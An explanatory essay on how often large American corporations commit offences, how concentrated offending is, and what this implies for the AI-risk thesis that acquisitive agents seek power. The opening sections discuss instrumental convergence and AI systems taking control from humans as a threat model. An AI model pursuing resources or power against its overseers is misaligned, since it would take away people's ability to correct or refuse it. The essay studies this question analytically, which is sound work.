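# How many large corporations commit serious offences, how concentrated the offending is, and what this says about acquisitive agents

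## What a base rate of corporate offending measures, and why it bears on acquisitive agents

Corporate crime is lawbreaking by a company, or by people acting for it, to further the company's ends. It includes fixing prices to raise the firm's profits, but not embezzling from the firm. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the subject in a 1939 lecture on what he called white-collar crime, and in 1949 he published a study of 70 large companies. Later researchers, including Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager, have tried to establish how many large firms break the law and how seriously. Their answers range from about a tenth of firms to nearly all of them. Much of that spread comes from what the researchers chose to count, so the figures are hard to interpret without first defining the terms.

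The numbers also bear on how acquisitive agents behave in general. An acquisitive agent gathers resources as a means to its ends, whatever those ends are. A large profit-seeking company is about the clearest example. *Crime* (2001), an entry on white-collar offending in the International Encyclopedia of the Social & Behavioral Sciences, borrows the sociologist James S. Coleman's phrase "purposive corporate actors" for such bodies. Some people who worry about advanced AI systems expect those systems to be acquisitive too, and to take control away from humans as a result. Companies are a natural source of evidence because many of them have been acquisitive for a long time, under laws that generate records. The comparison has also been used to argue against the worry. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, put corporations in the place of AI systems in the standard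 argument for catastrophe and concluded that the argument proves too much.

### Weak and strong instrumental convergence

The worry rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to seek the same means. Money, for example, is useful to a charity, a football club and a drug cartel. The weak form of the thesis is only that most agents have some reason to gain resources, because resources make them more likely to achieve their goals. The strong form is that such agents will usually act on that reason, and go so far that people lose control over events.

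Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 statement that certain means would help an agent across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates the claim that these means would help agents (Goal Realization) from the claim that agents will pursue them (Goal Pursuit). The argument for catastrophe needs a stronger claim than either, that agents would pursue these means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Disempowering people here means taking away their ability to decide, refuse or resist, which is different from harming or cheating them.

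Thorstad uses money as an example. It would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis and defines "default" precisely. He considers an agent that maximises expected utility and whose final goals are drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. A means is convergent if this agent is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. Tarsney finds that power meets this definition, at least in part. He also proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options an agent might face, so the tendency is often no help in predicting what an agent will do until one knows something about what it wants. The tendency is more predictive for agents with a good chance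 of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and very few companies have come close to having that chance.

Corporate offending bears on the question raised by Thorstad's bank example. Large firms clearly have a reason to want more money, so the weak form is hardly in dispute for them. The dispute is over how often they break the rules to get it, which a count of offences roughly measures. The count does not measure disempowerment, because a company that overcharges its customers cheats them but leaves them as able to sue, vote or shop elsewhere as before. A high rate of offending would therefore show that scruples and laws restrain acquisitive agents less than one might hope, but it would not establish the strong form. A low rate would count against the view that such agents routinely break constraints, though it might also mean only that the firms feared getting caught.

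### Criminal, civil and administrative offences

A company can break criminal, civil or administrative law, and the same conduct may break all three. In a criminal case, a prosecutor must prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, often including intent. A convicted company faces a fine or probation because it can't be imprisoned. In a civil case, a government body sues in court for a money penalty or an injunction, usually under a lower standard of proof. In an administrative case, an agency uses its own powers to issue warning letters, orders, recalls and penalties. An enforcement action is any of these formal steps against a firm, from a warning letter to a criminal conviction.

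Whether a case is handled administratively, in civil court or as a criminal matter depends a good deal on which agency found it. Simpson and Yeager (2015), in *Building a Comprehensive White-Collar Violations Data System*, describe the powers of three American agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency can use any of the three routes, and has its own criminal investigators, who can make arrests. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and advertising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, have only the administrative and civil routes. All three agencies depend on the Justice Department to prosecute.

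Few federal cases against listed companies are criminal. *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) covers 10,812 such cases from 1996 onward, involving accounting fraud, bribery, pollution and anti-competitive conduct. About 57 per cent were administrative, 38 per cent civil and under 5 per cent criminal. The criminal share was nearly 17 per cent for accounting fraud and bribery, but only about half of one per cent (42 of 7,988 cases) for pollution and anti-competitive conduct, although the statutes allow criminal prosecution for these offences. In fiscal year 2017, federal courts sentenced 131 organisations of all kinds, including partnerships and nonprofits.

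Several things keep the number down. Agencies have small staffs, and a consent order (a settlement whose terms bind the firm) takes far less work than a trial. Statutes often provide a civil or administrative remedy for conduct that could also be criminal. Since the 1990s, federal prosecutors have also relied heavily on deferred and non-prosecution agreements, in which they suspend or drop criminal charges in return for payments and promised reforms. The way a case was handled is therefore a poor guide to how serious the conduct was, and even a warning letter may concern a serious violation.

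Scholars have long disagreed about whether the non-criminal cases are "crimes" at all. The lawyer and sociologist Paul Tappan argued in 1947 that only the criminal process can establish that a crime took place, because of what it requires on intent and proof. Clinard and Yeager instead counted any corporate act that the state punishes, under any body of law. Tappan has a point about proof, since a firm may settle a civil case it could have won. But his rule would cut Simpson's 10,812 cases to 511 at most, and would make companies' measured lawfulness depend on prosecutors' habits. The neutral word "offence" can be used for all three kinds of case, as long as each rate is reported with the kinds it includes.

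### The basic measures, with ten invented firms

Suppose a researcher follows ten firms for five years and, by some miracle, knows both what they did and what the authorities recorded.

| Firm | Offences committed | Offences recorded |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 6 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 0 |
| F | 3 | 0 |
| G | 3 | 0 |
| H, I, J | 0 | 0 |
| All ten | 40 | 10 |

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a stated group of firms with at least one offence of a stated kind in a stated period. In this record, four of the ten firms have an offence, so the base rate is 40 per cent. Incidence is the number of offences per firm in the period. Here it is 1.0, because there are ten offences among ten firms. Incidence can change without the base rate changing. If firm A had 60 recorded offences instead of six, incidence would rise to 6.4 and the base rate would stay at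 40 per cent.

Concentration is the degree to which a small share of firms accounts for a large share of offences. Here one firm in ten accounts for 60 per cent of recorded offences. Repeat offending, or recidivism, is a further offence by a firm that already has one on record. Two of the four recorded offenders, A and B, reoffended.

The detection rate is the share of offences that come to light, in this case 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The true base rate is 70 per cent, but a researcher cannot find it by dividing the recorded base rate of 40 per cent by the detection rate, which gives an impossible 160 per cent. The researcher would need to know which firms committed the hidden offences. If firms A to D had committed all of them, the true base rate would equal the recorded 40 per cent. Incomplete detection also distorts the other measures. The authorities caught half of firm A's offences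 but only a seventh of the other firms', so A's recorded share of offences is 60 per cent when its true share is 30 per cent, and a researcher with only the right-hand column could not detect the difference.

In practice, researchers have only the figures in the right-hand column. Simpson thinks that nobody can establish the true incidence or prevalence of business crime without systematic data, and that the United States has no such data. Dozens of federal agencies hold the records, each in formats that suit its own administration.

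### Four choices behind any rate

Every published rate depends on which firms the researcher took, which offences, whose records, and how long a period.

Large firms are not representative of all firms, and the difference can reverse a finding. Simpson notes that the companies that end up in criminal court tend to be small and young, but she also cites an analysis in which a greater percentage of large firms than of small ones had convictions. Both can be true because there are so many more small firms. The choice of firms can also exclude offenders. One of Simpson's own studies, as Simpson and Yeager recount, followed 52 manufacturers from 1927 to 1981 and included only companies that had stayed in business for most or all of that time. A firm that failed early, perhaps because of its offences, could not appear in it. The base rate also depends on what counts as one firm, and researchers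 differ on whether to attribute subsidiaries' offences to the parent corporation, the company at the top of the group. If firm C in the table belonged to firm A, there would be nine firms and three recorded offenders, and the base rate would fall from 40 to 33 per cent. If A instead owned firm E, which has no recorded offences, the rate would rise to 44 per cent.

The rate also depends on which offences are counted. In *How Lawless Are Big Companies?*, written for *Fortune* magazine, Ross (1980) counted five types of crime since 1970: bribery, criminal fraud, illegal political contributions, tax evasion and criminal antitrust violations. Of 1,043 major corporations, 117 (11 per cent) had been involved in at least one. The list excluded pollution, unsafe workplaces and dangerous products, and adding them could only have raised the figure. Some researchers include a wide range of offences and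 grade them as serious, moderate or minor, but their grading rules differ, so what counts as serious depends on the study. In her study of the 52 manufacturers, Simpson used the degree of harm and the kind of victim to rank price-fixing and illegal mergers as serious and most unfair advertising as trivial. She also defined a middle category but did not use it because the risk of coding errors was too high.

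Counts of corporate offending depend on the stage at which cases are counted. Counting cases when an agency opens them includes some firms that did nothing wrong, while counting only final decisions misses every case the agency dropped or diverted. Simpson and Yeager compare the first method to counting street crimes known to the police. Counts also depend on how often firms must report. When Yeager studied water pollution in New Jersey, many of the violations came from reports that factories had to file on their own discharges, some monthly and some quarterly. Factories with more reports to file had more occasions to report a violation, so he had to adjust for the difference. Enforcement effort also changes over time. Brattle's *Trends in White Collar Crime 2025* (2026), a consultancy's study of financial fraud prosecutions, examines how recent changes in leadership, priorities and staffing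 at the Justice Department have affected enforcement. A fall in cases after such changes need not mean that companies are behaving better.

### Risk over many years

The length of the period is the one choice whose effect simple arithmetic can show. Let p be the chance that a firm commits at least one offence in a given year. Its chance of a clean year is 1 − p, its chance of T clean years in a row is (1 − p)^T, and so its chance of at least one offence in T years is

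1 − (1 − p)^T

| Yearly risk p | 2 years | 10 years | 45 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 99% |

The table includes the last column because Sutherland followed his companies for about 45 years on average. A yearly risk of 5 per cent would look low in a two-year study, but over 45 years it would leave only one firm in ten with a clean record. Ross's 11 per cent over roughly ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 1.2 per cent, or about 41 per cent over 45 years. Most large companies can therefore have broken the law at some point even if hardly any do so in a given year.

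These figures hold only if every firm runs the same risk each year and each year's result is independent of the last. Neither condition is likely to hold for real companies. Suppose the average yearly risk is 5 per cent, but a fifth of firms have a risk of 21 per cent and the rest have a risk of 1 per cent. After 45 years, about 49 per cent of firms will have offended, compared with 90 per cent in the table. In the extreme case, one firm in ten offends every year and the other nine never do. The share of firms that have ever offended is then 10 per cent after one year and still 10 per cent after a century. For a given average risk, any variation between firms makes the long-run share lower than the formula gives.

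A yearly rate of 10 per cent could therefore mean that nearly every large company commits a serious offence sooner or later, or that a few offend persistently while most obey the law. The difference matters to anyone who wants to learn from companies how acquisitive agents behave. If nearly all companies offend eventually, breaking the rules for gain is close to normal conduct for such an agent, given enough time. If only a few do, most such agents want the gain but do not break the rules to get it.

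## Counts of official actions against the largest American firms

### Sutherland's 70 companies

Sutherland looked for every decision that a court or commission had made against the 70 largest industrial and mercantile corporations in the United States during their existence, about 45 years on average. He found 980, or about 14 per company, with at least one against every company. Criminal courts had made 158 of them (16 per cent). Sutherland's *White Collar Crime Is Organized Crime* (1949), a chapter of the book in which he published the study, describes 97.1 per cent of the companies (68 of the 70) as recidivists because they had two or more adverse decisions. Two is a low threshold when the average is 14 decisions in 45 years, so "recidivist" here does not necessarily mean a company that went back to crime after the authorities caught it.

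Sutherland (1945) had published a narrower count a few years earlier, in *Is "White Collar Crime" Crime?*, which covered only the laws on antitrust, false advertising, labour relations, and the infringement of patents, copyrights and trademarks. He found 547 adverse decisions, an average of 7.8 per company, and every company had at least one. Only 49 of the decisions (9 per cent) came from criminal courts.

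Sutherland nevertheless argued that 473 of the 547 were decisions that a crime had taken place. His test was whether the law described the conduct as socially injurious and provided a penalty for it. He thought an act was criminal if it was punishable, whether or not anyone punished it, just as a thief on probation is still a thief. At the time, a violation of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, was a misdemeanour even if the government asked for an injunction instead of prosecuting, or if an injured competitor sued for triple damages. He set aside 74 infringement decisions in which the court had awarded no such extra damages, though he suspected that many of them involved wilful infringement too.

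The length of the period largely explains why no company escaped. An average of 14 decisions per company in 45 years is roughly one every three years. If decisions had fallen on companies at random at that rate, a given company's chance of having none after 45 years would have been less than one in a million. Even a company with a tenth of the average risk would have had about a 75 per cent chance of at least one. A base rate of 100 per cent over such a period is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary year.

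The decisions were also concentrated in time, with 63 per cent of the 547 in the earlier count falling in the nine years from 1935 to 1943. That is about 0.55 decisions per company per year, against about 0.09 in the years before. If decisions had fallen at random among the companies, a two-year study would have found at least one decision against about two thirds of them in the 1935 to 1943 period, but against only about one in six before 1935.

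Sutherland attributed the sixfold increase in official actions in 1935 to the Depression, when businessmen lost much of their standing and the government then multiplied its spending on enforcement and passed new laws to regulate them. This is more plausible than a sixfold increase in lawbreaking. One of the four kinds of law he covered, the National Labor Relations Act, dates only from 1935. His totals therefore depend on how vigorously the authorities enforced the law as well as on how the companies behaved.

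Two further features limit what the study can show. Sutherland started from companies that had already become the largest in the country, so he left out any that had offended and failed, or had obeyed the law and stayed small. The book also identifies the companies by numbers and letters instead of names. He explained that scientific writing often conceals the identity of living offenders, and that his theory of criminal behaviour did not depend on the names. He admitted that this meant leaving out the citations, which would have filled about a quarter of the book. Readers could repeat the search from the sources he described, but they could not check his entries one by one.

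### How Clinard and Yeager built their count

Clinard and Yeager's *Corporate Crime* (1980) covered many more companies and many more kinds of law, but only two years. The US Justice Department funded the study behind the book, which came out in 1979. The researchers, at the University of Wisconsin, began with the 620 largest manufacturing, wholesale, retail and service companies, all with annual sales of at least $300 million. They dropped 38, mostly because the company had not been an independent parent corporation throughout 1975 and 1976. That left 582: 477 manufacturers, 66 retailers, 21 service companies and 18 wholesalers. Their sales averaged $1.7 billion.

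The team then tried to find every administrative, civil or criminal action that 24 federal agencies had begun or completed against these companies in the two years. They had also hoped to include state and local actions, and found 197, but the records were too incomplete to use.

They counted "cases of violation", each of which was one company's part in one set of facts. If an agency and a court both acted over the same pollution by a company, that was one case, while a Justice Department charge against four companies for a single price-fixing conspiracy was four. The team recorded up to five violations per case, so their totals for violations are somewhat higher than their totals for cases. They used "violation" for any action that an agency had begun, and separately counted actions that had ended in a sanction.

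No central record of such actions existed, and the team pieced one together from four main sources:

- the agencies themselves, through published reports and direct requests;
- commercial services that report legal decisions to lawyers;
- the annual reports that companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which have a section on legal proceedings;
- a computer search of the *Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Times* and trade journals.

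The agencies supplied most of the cases, though not always in a convenient form. One sent photocopies of more than a thousand orders and left the team to search them for the companies in the study. Another kept its records in some 90 area offices. The tax authority could disclose only cases that went to appeal, so the study found just five tax violations, at three companies, and this low count is not evidence that the firms' tax returns were honest.

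The companies' own reports were less informative than the team had hoped, because the rules let a company leave out most damages claims worth less than 10 per cent of its current assets, a threshold of about $60 million for the average company in the study. The team also wrote to the chief lawyers of 35 companies to ask for details of particular cases. Ten replied, but only one sent useful information.

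The researchers estimate in their summary that they undercounted government actions by a third or more, but in their results chapter they say more cautiously that the undercount may be as high as a quarter to a third. Under either estimate, the true number of actions per company was higher than they reported, though the base rate may not have been.

Reiss and Biderman (1980) reviewed the federal information systems at about the same time in *Data Sources on White-Collar Law-Breaking*, and they too concluded that the data were vast but had serious problems.

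### Serious, moderate and minor

A count that gives a late form the same weight as a price-fixing ring is not much use, and the team knew it. They ranked each case as serious, moderate or minor. For three agencies they could follow an existing scale:

- The Food and Drug Administration put recalls into three classes according to the likely harm to health.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Administration separated hazards that could well cause death or serious injury from those that probably would not.
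- For spills of oil or chemicals, the Coast Guard supplied thresholds by volume. More than 100,000 gallons was serious, 50,000 gallons or more was moderate, and anything less was minor.

Most other agencies had no usable scale, so the staff made one. They considered whether the company had repeated the violation, whether it knew it was breaking the law, how much of the company was involved and how long the violation lasted. They also looked at how much money consumers, competitors or the government lost, whether large numbers of unsafe products had reached the public, and whether employees or consumers had suffered economically. Refusing to remedy the violation, for instance by recalling a product or reinstating a worker, also counted against the company.

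The team also applied some blanket rules. It always rated failures to file reports or keep records as minor, and every financial case from the Securities and Exchange Commission as serious. It never rated antitrust or other trade cases as minor. Price-fixing, monopolisation and mergers between direct competitors were serious, while misleading advertising and price discrimination were moderate. Simpson treated most unfair advertising as trivial in her study of 52 manufacturers, so the same conduct could receive a higher grade in one study than in the other.

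At least two staff members discussed each decision, and they favoured the company when in doubt. They accepted that not every reader would agree with the grades. They considered asking students, academics or the public to do the ranking, but decided that these people would not know the laws or the range of violations well enough. That is probably right, but it means most of the grades rest on one small team's judgement.

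### Most companies had a case

In the two years, the agencies began 1,553 cases against the 582 parent corporations. Of these companies, 350 (60 per cent) had at least one case and 232 (40 per cent) had none. The average was 2.7 cases per company, or 4.4 among those with any.

Manufacturers had slightly worse records than the rest. Of the 477 manufacturers, 300 (63 per cent) had at least one case, and 200 (42 per cent) had two or more. For serious or moderate violations alone, 222 (46.5 per cent) had at least one, and 120 (25 per cent) had two or more.

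These figures are easy to misquote as rates of serious offending. The company-by-company counts put serious and moderate violations together, so they do not give the share of manufacturers with a serious one. All that follows from them is that it was no higher than 46.5 per cent. The team did separate the grades when they counted cases. Among 1,467 graded cases against manufacturers, 28 per cent were serious, 34 per cent moderate and 38 per cent minor. (This set is slightly larger because it includes older cases that ended in a sanction during the two years.)

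The mix varied a great deal by kind of law, as the following figures for manufacturers show.

| Kind of violation | Companies with at least one | Violations | Share of graded cases ranked serious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product safety and quality | 118 (25%) | 623 | 20.1% |
| Environmental | 129 (27%) | 507 | 4.2% |
| Labour | 112 (23%) | 263 | 39.8% |
| Administrative | 96 (20%) | 171 | 25.6% |
| Financial | 29 (6%) | 76 | 64.3% |
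| Antitrust and other trade | 60 (13%) | 71 | 72.5% |
| Other | 12 (3%) | 13 | too few to compare |

Pollution and defective products made up about two thirds of the violations, but antitrust and financial cases were much more likely to be serious. Part of that difference comes from the blanket rules, under which trade cases were never rated minor and small spills always were. Sorting by kind of law also does not separate offences that harmed or cheated people from any that took away their power to decide.

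The typical action was also mild. The agencies used warnings about twice as often as any other sanction. More than 80 per cent of the monetary penalties were for $5,000 or less, and fewer than 1 per cent were for more than $1 million.

Clinard and Yeager drew the moderate conclusion that the world of giant corporations "does not necessarily require illegal behavior in order to compete successfully", because 40 per cent of the companies had no case. This inference is weaker than it looks. The researchers also thought that official actions might reflect only a small part of the lawbreaking, so some of the 232 companies had presumably broken the law without a federal agency acting on it, or without the team finding out. Sutherland's 70 companies also show that two years without a case do not establish a clean history. Still, if companies had needed to break the law to survive at the top of American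 business, it would be odd for so many to go two years without a recorded case, when even a warning counted as one.

### Half of the violations came from 38 manufacturers

The cases were concentrated in a small number of companies. Thirty-eight manufacturers (8 per cent) had ten or more actions each, and together they accounted for 892 of the 1,724 violations by manufacturers (52 per cent). One company had 62 cases. Of the other manufacturers, 177 had none and 100 had one.

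The degree of concentration is nearly the same when small matters, such as every leak a refinery reports, are left out and only serious or moderate violations are counted. In the published distribution, manufacturers had 682 of these violations. Half of them (342) belonged to just 32 companies, about 7 per cent of manufacturers. The other 340 belonged to companies with between one and four each.

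Concentration did depend on the kind of law. The 38 companies with ten or more actions had 65 per cent of the product violations and 59 per cent of the environmental ones, but only 26 per cent of the labour violations and 27 per cent of the trade violations. Outside products and the environment, their share of all violations was 31 per cent. That is still about four times their share of manufacturers, though a long way from half. (Ranking companies by their labour violations alone would pick out a different group and give a higher figure for labour.)

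A few companies accounted for many of these violations. Eleven had 188 of the 233 violations involving mechanically dangerous products, a category that included vehicle defects, and 20 had 233 of the 311 for water pollution.

The oil refining, motor vehicle and drug industries accounted for 46 per cent of the cases but 14 per cent of the manufacturers (64 of the 445 that the team could assign to an industry).

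| Industry | Companies | With any case | With a serious or moderate case | Cases | Serious or moderate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil refining | 28 | 22 | 20 | 289 | 70 |
| Motor vehicles | 19 | 18 | 17 | 238 | 142 |
| Drugs | 17 | 17 | 15 | 134 | 81 |

About 90 per cent of the companies in these industries had at least one case, and about 80 per cent had a serious or moderate one. The main type of case varied by industry. Environmental cases made up 229 of the 289 in oil refining, and most of them were minor. Product cases made up 171 of the 238 in motor vehicles and 109 of the 134 in drugs.

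The industries rank differently when only serious and moderate cases are counted. Oil refining falls from 3.2 times its proportional share to 1.7 times, while motor vehicle companies rise from 3.9 to 5.0 times and drug companies from 2.5 to 3.2. In a new introduction to a later edition of Clinard and Yeager's book, Clinard describes pharmaceuticals as the industry with the most violations. In the 1970s, oil refining had the most cases.

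A weakness of these comparisons is that oil and car companies were among the largest in the country, and a company with more plants and products has more occasions to offend. The researchers said they ran out of time to control for size within each industry. They also did not test, in these comparisons, whether the clustering was greater than chance would produce among companies with such different opportunities to offend.

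### Objections to the count

An action begun is only an accusation, so calling it a violation assumes the company was guilty. The researchers acknowledged this, comparing actions begun to arrests or prosecutions and completed actions to convictions. Only 33 of the 1,553 cases (2 per cent) were later dismissed, and the share of firms with a completed action was also just over 60 per cent.

That is somewhat reassuring, but a completed sanction is much weaker evidence of an offence than a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. More than 85 per cent of the completed sanctions were administrative, and the most common was a warning, which an agency can issue without a hearing. A company that signs a consent order does not admit guilt.

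Another complaint is that recalls and oil spills are counted in the same total as frauds. The most awkward case is the "voluntary" recall, in which a car maker found a defect, notified the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and recalled the vehicles itself. The agency did not even send a formal letter afterwards. Nearly all of the agency's activity in the study was of this kind. The team found only one order to recall vehicles, and four more orders to companies that were carrying out their own recalls badly.

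After what it described as long consideration, the team decided to count voluntary recalls as enforcement actions. Enforcement officials had told the team that such recalls usually resulted from government pressure or from a company's fear of bad publicity and lawsuits. The team also reasoned that a defective vehicle broke the law no matter who discovered the defect, and that leaving out the recalls would have grossly under-represented the car makers.

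The last reason is circular because it assumes that the car makers' true rate was high. The second is better, but counting on that basis does not distinguish a company that finds and corrects its own mistake from one that hides it. That distinction matters for judging whether companies knowingly break rules for gain.

The researchers asked whether spills, an offence that requires no fault, were comparable to offences for which somebody was to blame. They left out spills of less than 500 gallons and relied on the grades for the rest. This worked fairly well for spills, since any under 50,000 gallons were graded minor and so excluded from the serious or moderate figures. It did not work for recalls, since 105 of the 171 product cases against motor vehicle companies were graded serious or moderate.

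How much this matters depends on the figure used. Spills and mechanical defects account for 508 of the 1,724 violations by manufacturers, or 29 per cent, so leaving them out would considerably change the incidence and the industry rankings. It would have less effect on the share of manufacturers with at least one case. Only 55 manufacturers had a spill on record and only 34 had a mechanical defect. Even if these were all different companies with no other violations, removing them would lower the share from 63 to 44 per cent. For serious or moderate violations, removing every company with a mechanical defect would lower the share from 46.5 to no less than 39 per cent. The real reductions would be smaller, because many of these companies had other cases.

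The study, whose stated main concern was manufacturing, also left out banks, insurers, transport companies, communications companies and utilities. Its results suggest that manufacturers are not representative of business as a whole, since 63 per cent of them had a case, against 50 of the 105 retailers, wholesalers and service companies (48 per cent). But neither figure is a good guide to the missing industries, whose rate could have been higher or lower.

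Subsidiaries are a larger gap. The researchers estimated that the companies in their original sample controlled about 9,000 wholly owned American subsidiaries. They included only the 101 with sales of at least $300 million, and analysed them separately from the parents. They agreed that a full record would cover every subsidiary, but said this was impossible, partly because official records often named a subsidiary without naming its owner. Attributing every subsidiary's violations to its parent could only have raised the number of parents with a case, perhaps by a lot, since a company with a clean record of its own might have owned dozens of subsidiaries.

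Finally, the study covers only two years. The researchers chose two rather than one because some consumer and environmental rules were new and a single year might have included too few actions. They decided against tracing a longer trend because agencies' budgets, staff and policies changed so much that a rise or fall would have been hard to interpret. The decisions Sutherland counted cluster after 1935, which suggests that this concern was justified.

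Two years are too few to tell whether nearly all large companies offend eventually or only some ever do. If every manufacturer ran the same steady risk of a serious or moderate violation, the share with at least one would rise from 46.5 per cent in two years to about 96 per cent in ten, but if the same companies offended every time, it would stay at 46.5 per cent. The concentration of cases makes an equal risk implausible, but it does not show whether the 255 manufacturers without a serious or moderate case were law-abiding or offended in other years. Only a longer record of the same companies could settle that, and the researchers wrote that such a follow-up would be a major contribution.

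## Counts of serious offences only, and enforcement databases since 2000

### Two magazine surveys of grave offences

Soon after Clinard and Yeager's study, Fortune published a ten-year record of large companies, compiled by journalists and limited to serious offences (Ross 1980). It listed 117 of 1,043 companies (11 per cent) for at least one of five crimes. It counted only cases that had ended in a conviction on federal criminal charges or in a consent decree or similar settlement, a stricter standard than that of Clinard and Yeager, who counted a case as soon as an agency began it. The 117 were still not all proven offenders, because a consent decree involves no admission of guilt.

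Ross concluded that corruption was not endemic to business as a whole but did seem endemic to certain industries and situations. In the beer and liquor trade, companies often gave retailers illegal rebates and free goods to promote their brands. He blamed much of the lawbreaking on pressure for profit, and thought corruption seemed to pay, at least in the short run. But 89 per cent of large companies had no such case in about ten years, so if he was right that corruption paid, most were either passing up profitable crimes or hiding them well.

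In 1982 the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* counted 115 offenders among the 500 largest companies over roughly the same decade, or 23 per cent. The magazine included civil penalties for serious misbehaviour, although Clinard summarised the figure as convictions for at least one serious crime. This wider definition may not explain why the rate was about twice Fortune's, because Fortune's 1,043 companies included many smaller ones. If nearly all of Fortune's 117 offenders were among the 500 largest, its rate for that group would also have been about 23 per cent.

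### From 37 per cent a year to 1.2 per cent

Fortune's 11 per cent in about ten years looks hard to reconcile with Clinard and Yeager's 60 per cent in two. The gap looks even larger if both are converted to yearly rates, assuming equal and independent risks. If 40 per cent of firms are clean after two years, the chance of a clean year is the square root of 0.40, or 0.63. The yearly risk is then 37 per cent, against about 1.2 per cent from Fortune's figure.

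| Count | Firms with at least one | Years | Equivalent yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinard and Yeager, any federal action | 60% | 2 | 37% |
| The same, manufacturers, serious or moderate only | 46.5% | 2 | 27% |
| The same, manufacturers, antitrust and other trade only | 13% | 2 | 6.5% |
| U.S. News | 23% | about 10 | 2.6% |
| Fortune | 11% | about 10 | 1.2% |

A company would face its next federal action within about three years on average, at a rate of 37 per cent a year, and its first grave case after about 85 years, at 1.2 per cent a year.

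The assumption of equal, independent risks is unrealistic, but there would still be a gap without it. If the same firms offended every year and the rest never did, the yearly rates would equal the published ones, 60 per cent for Clinard and Yeager and 11 per cent for Fortune. Between these two extremes, Clinard and Yeager's yearly rate would be 37 to 60 per cent and Fortune's 1.2 to 11 per cent, so the ranges do not overlap.

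Most of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Most of Clinard and Yeager's cases involved pollution, defective products, labour disputes or paperwork, all of which Fortune left out. Among the 477 manufacturers, 60 had an antitrust or other trade case and 29 had a financial one. Counting only those two kinds of case would have found at most 89 offenders (19 per cent) in two years, or about 10 per cent a year. Limiting the count to the kinds of law nearest to Fortune's therefore lowers the yearly rate from 37 per cent to between 6.5 and 10 per cent, depending on how many companies had both kinds of case.

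Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how far a case had to proceed before it was counted. Clinard and Yeager counted any formal action, and their trade cases included misleading advertising and price discrimination. Among trade cases, Fortune counted only criminal antitrust violations. These would be a small share if the 1970s resembled the later period in which Simpson found hardly any criminal cases over pollution or anti-competitive conduct. Fortune's journalists may also have missed some cases.

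The surveys are therefore compatible. In the 1970s a large American company could expect a federal agency to take some action against it every few years, but most such companies went a decade without a recorded case of bribery, fraud or criminal price-fixing.

### Violation Tracker

Philip Mattera was one of the researchers on the Fortune story. Rapp and O'Keefe (2021) write in *Chart* that searching the files of various regulators gave him the idea of a central source for such records. In 2015 he launched one, Violation Tracker, at Good Jobs First, a non-profit watchdog in Washington. By June 2025 the database held 685,000 cases going back to 2000, according to *Philip Mattera on Tracking Corporate Crime*, an interview with him in Corporate Crime Reporter.

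The staff download the biggest federal datasets and find the rest by reading thousands of press releases and reports. They include civil and criminal cases from federal, state and some local authorities, along with certain kinds of class action and other mass lawsuits. They leave out cases with no monetary penalty or one below $5,000. Most of what Clinard and Yeager counted would not qualify, since warnings were the most common sanction in their study. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, generally stops sales of a dangerous product instead of fining the maker, so its cases appear only if the Justice Department takes them up and obtains money.

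The $5,000 floor selects cases by the size of the fine, which is at best a rough guide to seriousness. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's fines are so low that many of its cases fall below the floor, but the agency still accounts for more than a third of all entries.

Official records usually name the offending business but not the group that owns it. Good Jobs First therefore matches businesses to more than 3,000 parent corporations by computer and then checks the matches by hand. This supplies the information on subsidiaries that was missing from Clinard and Yeager's count. The parents are large companies, included regardless of their record, and some smaller ones that the staff added because their penalties were large. Agencies often announce the same settlement separately, so the staff also remove duplicate amounts from each parent's total.

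Almost all large companies appear in this database at least once. Mattera told Corporate Crime Reporter that any sizeable company with operations in the United States has cases in it. One member of the Fortune 500, Yum China, is missing because it has no American operations. The result matches Sutherland's, and for the same reason. A large employer has thousands of chances to incur a $5,000 fine over 25 years, so having incurred at least one is weak evidence of how it usually behaves.

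Counting only serious offences is more informative. In *The High Cost of Misconduct*, Mattera and Standaert (2024) found that more than 500 parent companies had paid criminal penalties since 2000. That is about one in six of the roughly 3,000 parents in the database over 24 years, or about 0.8 per cent a year. The figure is rough, and smaller companies that were listed because of their penalties push it up. It is still the nearest modern counterpart to Fortune's 1.2 per cent and is of the same order, even though it covers every kind of federal crime and includes deferred and non-prosecution agreements.

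By early 2024, penalties and settlements since 2000 had passed $1 trillion, and 127 parent companies had paid more than $1 billion each. Appel (2025) reports a later analysis of the same database that counted more than 180,000 fines totalling $354 billion from 2020 to 2024. Adding this to the totals for earlier years gives about $1.1 trillion by the end of 2024, though the later analysis may have treated duplicates differently.

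Total yearly penalties rose from about $7 billion in the early 2000s to more than $50 billion in recent years, a fourfold increase after inflation. Mattera and Standaert call this a continuous corporate crime wave, and presume that the profits of wrongdoing exceed the penalties. The totals cannot establish either point, because they would also have grown if authorities had demanded more money for the same conduct, and the database has no figures on what the companies gained.

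The industries that account for the most money are quite different from those that account for the most cases. The shares below come from a version of the database from about mid-2024 and cover only the cases that Good Jobs First had matched to a parent company.

| Industry | Penalties | Share of penalties | Cases | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial services | $389 billion | 42% | 7,780 | 6% |
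| Pharmaceuticals | $120 billion | 13% | 1,285 | 1% |
| Oil and gas | $56 billion | 6% | 6,602 | 5% |
| Motor vehicles | $47 billion | 5% | 1,117 | 1% |
| Utilities | $46 billion | 5% | 3,106 | 2% |
| Mining | $3 billion | 0.3% | 15,900 | 12% |
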